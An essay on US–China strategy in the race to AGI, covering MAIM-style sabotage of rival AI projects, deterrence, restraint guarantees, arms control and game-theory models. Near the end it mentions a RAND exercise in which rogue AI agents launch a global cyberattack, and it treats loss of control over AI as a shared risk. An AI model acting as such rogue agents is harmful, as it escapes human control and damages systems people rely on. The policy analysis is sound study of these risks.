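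Supporters of MAIM reply that AI companies are easy to spy on. Hendrycks has also suggested a more specific trigger, the point at which AI systems improve their successors without human researchers. That is clearer than "a bid for dominance", but the evidence would still be inside a company's computers. To avoid acting too late, a government might have to act before it had proof, and its suspicions could be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

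The sabotage must then do enough damage to matter. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the company can keep copies of its model elsewhere. If an attack destroyed 30 per cent of the computing power for a six-month training run, the run would take about eight and a half months, so the attacker would have risked a war for a delay of two and a half months. Destroying all the computing power would be much harder. If ten data centres could each finish the work and an attacker had an 80 per cent chance of disabling each, its chance of disabling all ten would be only about 11 per cent.

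Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage would be relatively easy and could range from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Malware that quietly spoiled a training run might delay its victim longer than a bomb would, because engineers would first have to work out what had gone wrong. Data centres are also vulnerable to ordinary weapons, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A victim that lost chips in such an attack would need new ones, and a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose status China disputes.

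Finally, the threat has to be credible and any fighting has to stay limited. Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, and past strikes on nuclear programmes give him some support, since the targets did not yet have nuclear weapons. Proponents reply that a state can start with spying and covert sabotage and move to open attacks only if those fail. If data centres were far from cities, an attacker could also strike them without killing many people.

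The milder steps are credible because they risk little, but they may also achieve little. Covert sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival knows that sabotage is possible and expects to suffer from it. An attack large enough to stop a national AI programme would be hard to hide and hard to distinguish from the start of a war.

MAIM takes its name and much of its appeal from mutual assured destruction, but it would require a state to decide when a rival has gone too far and then attack first. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that wants peace can wait, because it has to use its weapons only if someone attacks it. Striking first makes MAIM closer to Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor, except that MAIM's target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage would also have to continue for as long as the rival kept trying.

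Some Americans are considering such attacks too, although the United States is ahead. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of CNAS urged Washington to study whether it could stop China from reaching AGI first, by means ranging from diplomacy to military strikes on data centres. He acknowledged that strikes might lead to general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

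### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller borrows three categories from traditional deterrence theory to group the ways a state could avert a preventive attack on its AI: protecting the AI, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. He applies them to both the United States and China.

Protection includes guarding, hiding and strengthening data centres and keeping spare capacity. It doesn't depend on promises about the future, but the state or its companies must pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever they left exposed. Protection also deters attacks only if they are expensive. If a cyberattack cost 1 and had a 5 per cent chance of doing damage worth 100 to the attacker, it would be worth trying even though it would usually fail.

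A cheaper option for the United States and China is to rely on their existing armed forces and threaten retaliation. That threat should deter large missile strikes, whose origin would be obvious, better than it deters sabotage that looks like an accident or an ordinary crime. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may not be enough either. Mueller suggests that a state losing the race would accept that damage to set back a rival with more advanced AI, as a chess player would gladly give up a rook for a queen.

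Reassurance discourages an attack by making peace look better. Mueller notes that Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders were very pessimistic about what would happen if they did not. The United States could offer China joint research, technology exchanges or more openness about its plans. But China may doubt these offers, because reputations change slowly and the United States could withdraw the benefits later.

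The approaches can also undermine one another. Some supporters of MAIM suggest that a state leave its data centres vulnerable to reassure a rival, but it can't do that and also make them as safe as possible. Mueller adds that even deliberate vulnerability would be hard to arrange in the United States, because the industry is large, has plenty of spare capacity and is mostly privately owned. He sees few drawbacks to getting better at identifying who carried out an attack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have the opposite incentive and are more likely to be heard.

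*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses mainly on protection. It proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Their model is the Cold War, when a government with a secure second strike did not have to launch at the first alarm. Similarly, a government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough in AI has less reason to attack to prevent it. A government can also start on this approach without a treaty, trust in its rival or an exact estimate of the rival's progress. The approach starts with weaknesses that a government can examine for itself, as Albert Wohlstetter's study of American bomber bases did.

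But Wohlstetter knew roughly what kind of attack American bombers had to survive, whereas an AI breakthrough might produce better cyberattacks, new sensors or something nobody has planned for. Spare data centres would not keep submarines hidden from new sensors. The strategy therefore needs a resilient AI industry and some of the slow work on submarines, decoys and communications that protects a nuclear deterrent. China might also see a well-protected American AI programme as preparation for an unstoppable race, much as Andropov saw Reagan's missile shield as preparation for a first strike.

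Companies may resist, since spare capacity and tighter security cost money and can slow them down. Jackson (2026) tries to answer this in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* by presenting resilience as a competitive advantage. He treats AI as several races at once, and a country can lose a long contest by recovering badly from one accident or attack. A company that needs to beat its competitor this year may still be unpersuaded.

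### Promising not to use the advantage

The leader could also try to convince others that it will not use AI to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They call the feared outcome "trampling", meaning the use of a decisive strategic advantage to end another country's independence. They accept that such an advantage may be impossible, but think fear of it could still cause a war.

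Promises are hard to sustain through a large shift in power. A public promise restrains a government because breaking it would do the government some harm, such as damaging its reputation. If an aggressive government would gain 1,000 from domination and lose 50 from the damage to its reputation, the promise will not restrain it. The damage may also shrink as the government's power grows, because weaker countries will have fewer ways to punish it. Gestures that require a sacrifice in advance are not much better, since an aggressive government might make them just to gain time.

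Intentions can also change. China might believe that today's American president would not abuse the advantage but doubt his successor, or doubt that anyone would stay moderate with so much power. Patell and Guest call these the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

They are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then trample China. Together these imply a 10 per cent chance that the United States tramples China. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 20 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 4 per cent. That might be enough to prevent a war, even if China still distrusted the United States.

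Patell and Guest also look for "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible. The less speculative ones they consider include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications (the documents that describe how an AI should behave) and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. They also discuss rules on personnel, internal use of the models and war powers.

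Patell and Guest rely on a Cold War precedent, when the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a war. The Soviet Union could observe at least some of the results, because missiles and submarines are large objects. A rival could read an AI model's published specification, but it could not easily check whether the armed forces used the same version. Engineers could also copy the model and retrain the copy without the restriction, which an American commander in the Cold War could not do with a missile.

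A narrower guarantee may be easier to check. States could promise not to use AI to threaten each other's nuclear deterrents, for example by tracking missile submarines or breaking into nuclear command networks. Nobody could fully verify what their computers were doing, but tracking a submarine fleet or shooting down its missiles would also require many drones, satellites or interceptors, which a treaty could limit. The promise not to break into command networks would remain almost impossible to verify.

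Private ownership of AI companies complicates any promise a government makes about AI. Delaney notes that independent American companies make many of the key decisions about AI, though he expects the US government to take more control if China starts sabotaging them. Patell and Guest point out that China may not see much difference between American companies and their government. After a Google DeepMind system mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power.

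### Why arms control fits AI badly

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so a state can hide a weapons project behind a commercial one. AI is also so widely used that inspectors who could tell the two apart would learn a great deal about the state's economy and armed forces.

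This is why they reject the popular idea of an AI version of the IAEA. IAEA inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking an advanced AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and information about how the armed forces use it.

Vaynman and Volpe would therefore focus on weapons that use AI and make them easier to tell from civilian systems. They use rockets as an example. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while their space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. These changes made the two easy to tell apart, although that was not their purpose.

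Vaynman and Volpe propose an AI cartel of leading states and companies. Its members would run military AI on separate hardware and networks, or give it technical markers that civilian systems lack. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to markets and get help with the costs.

A marker can prove that a system is military, but a missing marker doesn't prove that it is civilian, because a cheating state would leave the marker off. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the leading powers will reach major breakthroughs at nearly the same time. If one state thought it could gain a decisive lead by cheating, belonging to the cartel would do little to restrain it.

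*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states locate existing AI chips, monitor them and halt progress before anyone builds AGI systems able to automate AI research. The limits would cover both civilian and military work, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. This would make cheating easier to define, but countries would also give up civilian benefits, possibly for decades. Hidden chips and more efficient algorithms would also become more dangerous over time.

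### The case for racing ahead

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The reasoning is that if a rival will build the technology anyway, and the first to get it will keep a lasting advantage, it is safer to be first. Sarah Kreps's case for shortening the uncertain period before AGI also supports moving quickly.

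The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how a rival would respond. It was secret and state-owned, and Germany, the enemy it was meant to beat, never came close to a bomb. AI companies advertise their progress, sell their products and employ people from many countries, and China already knows that the race exists.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to build advanced AI are also reasons not to race. If AI is powerful enough to justify a race, a rival has a strong reason to stop the leader, by war if necessary. The leader can avoid that danger only if the rival does not understand what is at stake, does not know about the project or thinks it can still win. But those who want to race assume that the rival understands the stakes, and a project of this size would probably be impossible to keep secret. A rival that thinks it can still win might not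 attack, but in that case the leader cannot be sure of winning.

That argument is strong against a race for lasting domination but weaker against a country that only wants to keep up, because its rivals would have less to fear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that the race is winner-takes-all. A country might win and still suffer a disaster, because companies in a hurry neglect safety. Even AI that followed its owner's instructions could help someone cause a catastrophe.

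James Fearon argues that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power. If he is right, it also gives its owner only limited power to coerce one, and states have much less reason to race or to sabotage each other. The runner-up could accept second place, but its leaders would have to believe this, and many of the people telling them about AI have a financial interest in persuading them that being first is decisive.

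### What models and exercises show

Several researchers have used game theory to study the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round in which the United States and China each choose between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. The table shows how this can happen, using invented scores that count relative power as well as growth.

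| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Own side cooperates | 5 | 1 |
| Own side sabotages | 6 | 2 |

Each side scores one point more by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does, so both sabotage and score 2 each. They would score 5 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a type of game that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s.

Repeated play often encourages cooperation, because a side that cheats loses the benefits of cooperating later. With these scores, and if one act of sabotage ended cooperation for good, both sides could keep cooperating as long as each round had at least a 25 per cent chance of leading to another. If a wonder weapon offered one side a final victory worth 60, that chance would have to be at least 92 per cent. In Root's models, wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry less stable.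 Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* explains that either of two rival countries may hurry for fear of giving the other a decisive edge, but both may slow down if they decide that the risks outweigh the benefits of being first.

Rivals may race to build AGI even when a disaster would hurt them all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gets nearly all the benefits but a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Suppose winning is worth 100, and any AGI carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that lowers each side's result by 1,000. If the rival is certain to build it, holding back gives an average result of −200, while building it first gives −100. Both sides would prefer 0,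 the result if nobody built it, but each races. Making the disaster ten times worse lowers both results by the same amount, so the decision does not change.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful about a moratorium. It assumes that a complete pause is safe and that a race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −100. A country with a 90 per cent chance of winning should prefer a joint pause if its loss from uncontrolled AI would exceed about 450. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, that threshold drops to about 110. Uncertainty about who is ahead can therefore make a pause more attractive, while making preventive attacks on suspicion more dangerous.

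These results differ mainly because of what each country expects its rival to do. A severe shared risk gives a country a reason to stop only if its rival will stop too. Verification can help, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that it may slow the race during development and then add instability near the end. Rivals would know that a state that was almost ready might need only a short sprint to break out of an agreement.

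The models also treat the United States and China as single players with known preferences. RAND's exercises are closer to how governments decide. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised an American president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have passed an AGI threshold and wanted government support.

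The participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they disagreed about what being first would mean. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This supports Burdette and Demelash's point about beliefs, although six discussions among invited Americans cannot show what a real president or Chinese officials would do.

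### What Washington and Beijing have done

Neither the United States nor China has officially adopted MAIM or any rival proposal as a complete strategy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and its armed forces have given contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the export limits will stop the two countries from reaching rough parity. The contracts may help American forces use AI well, but they make it harder to persuade China that the companies are separate from the state.

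The September 2026 agreement on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel is closer to what Mueller recommends. The two sides could use the dialogue to discuss which projects each would consider threatening, since MAIM has no agreed threshold and any treaty would need one. But a government that says at what point it would attack also tells its rival how far it can safely go.

The incident channel could help when neither side can easily trace sabotage. In another exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack, and participants needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A real government might blame its main rival for such an attack. The channel would be most useful if both sides agreed in advance to call each other about an unexplained failure at a major data centre before deciding it was an attack.
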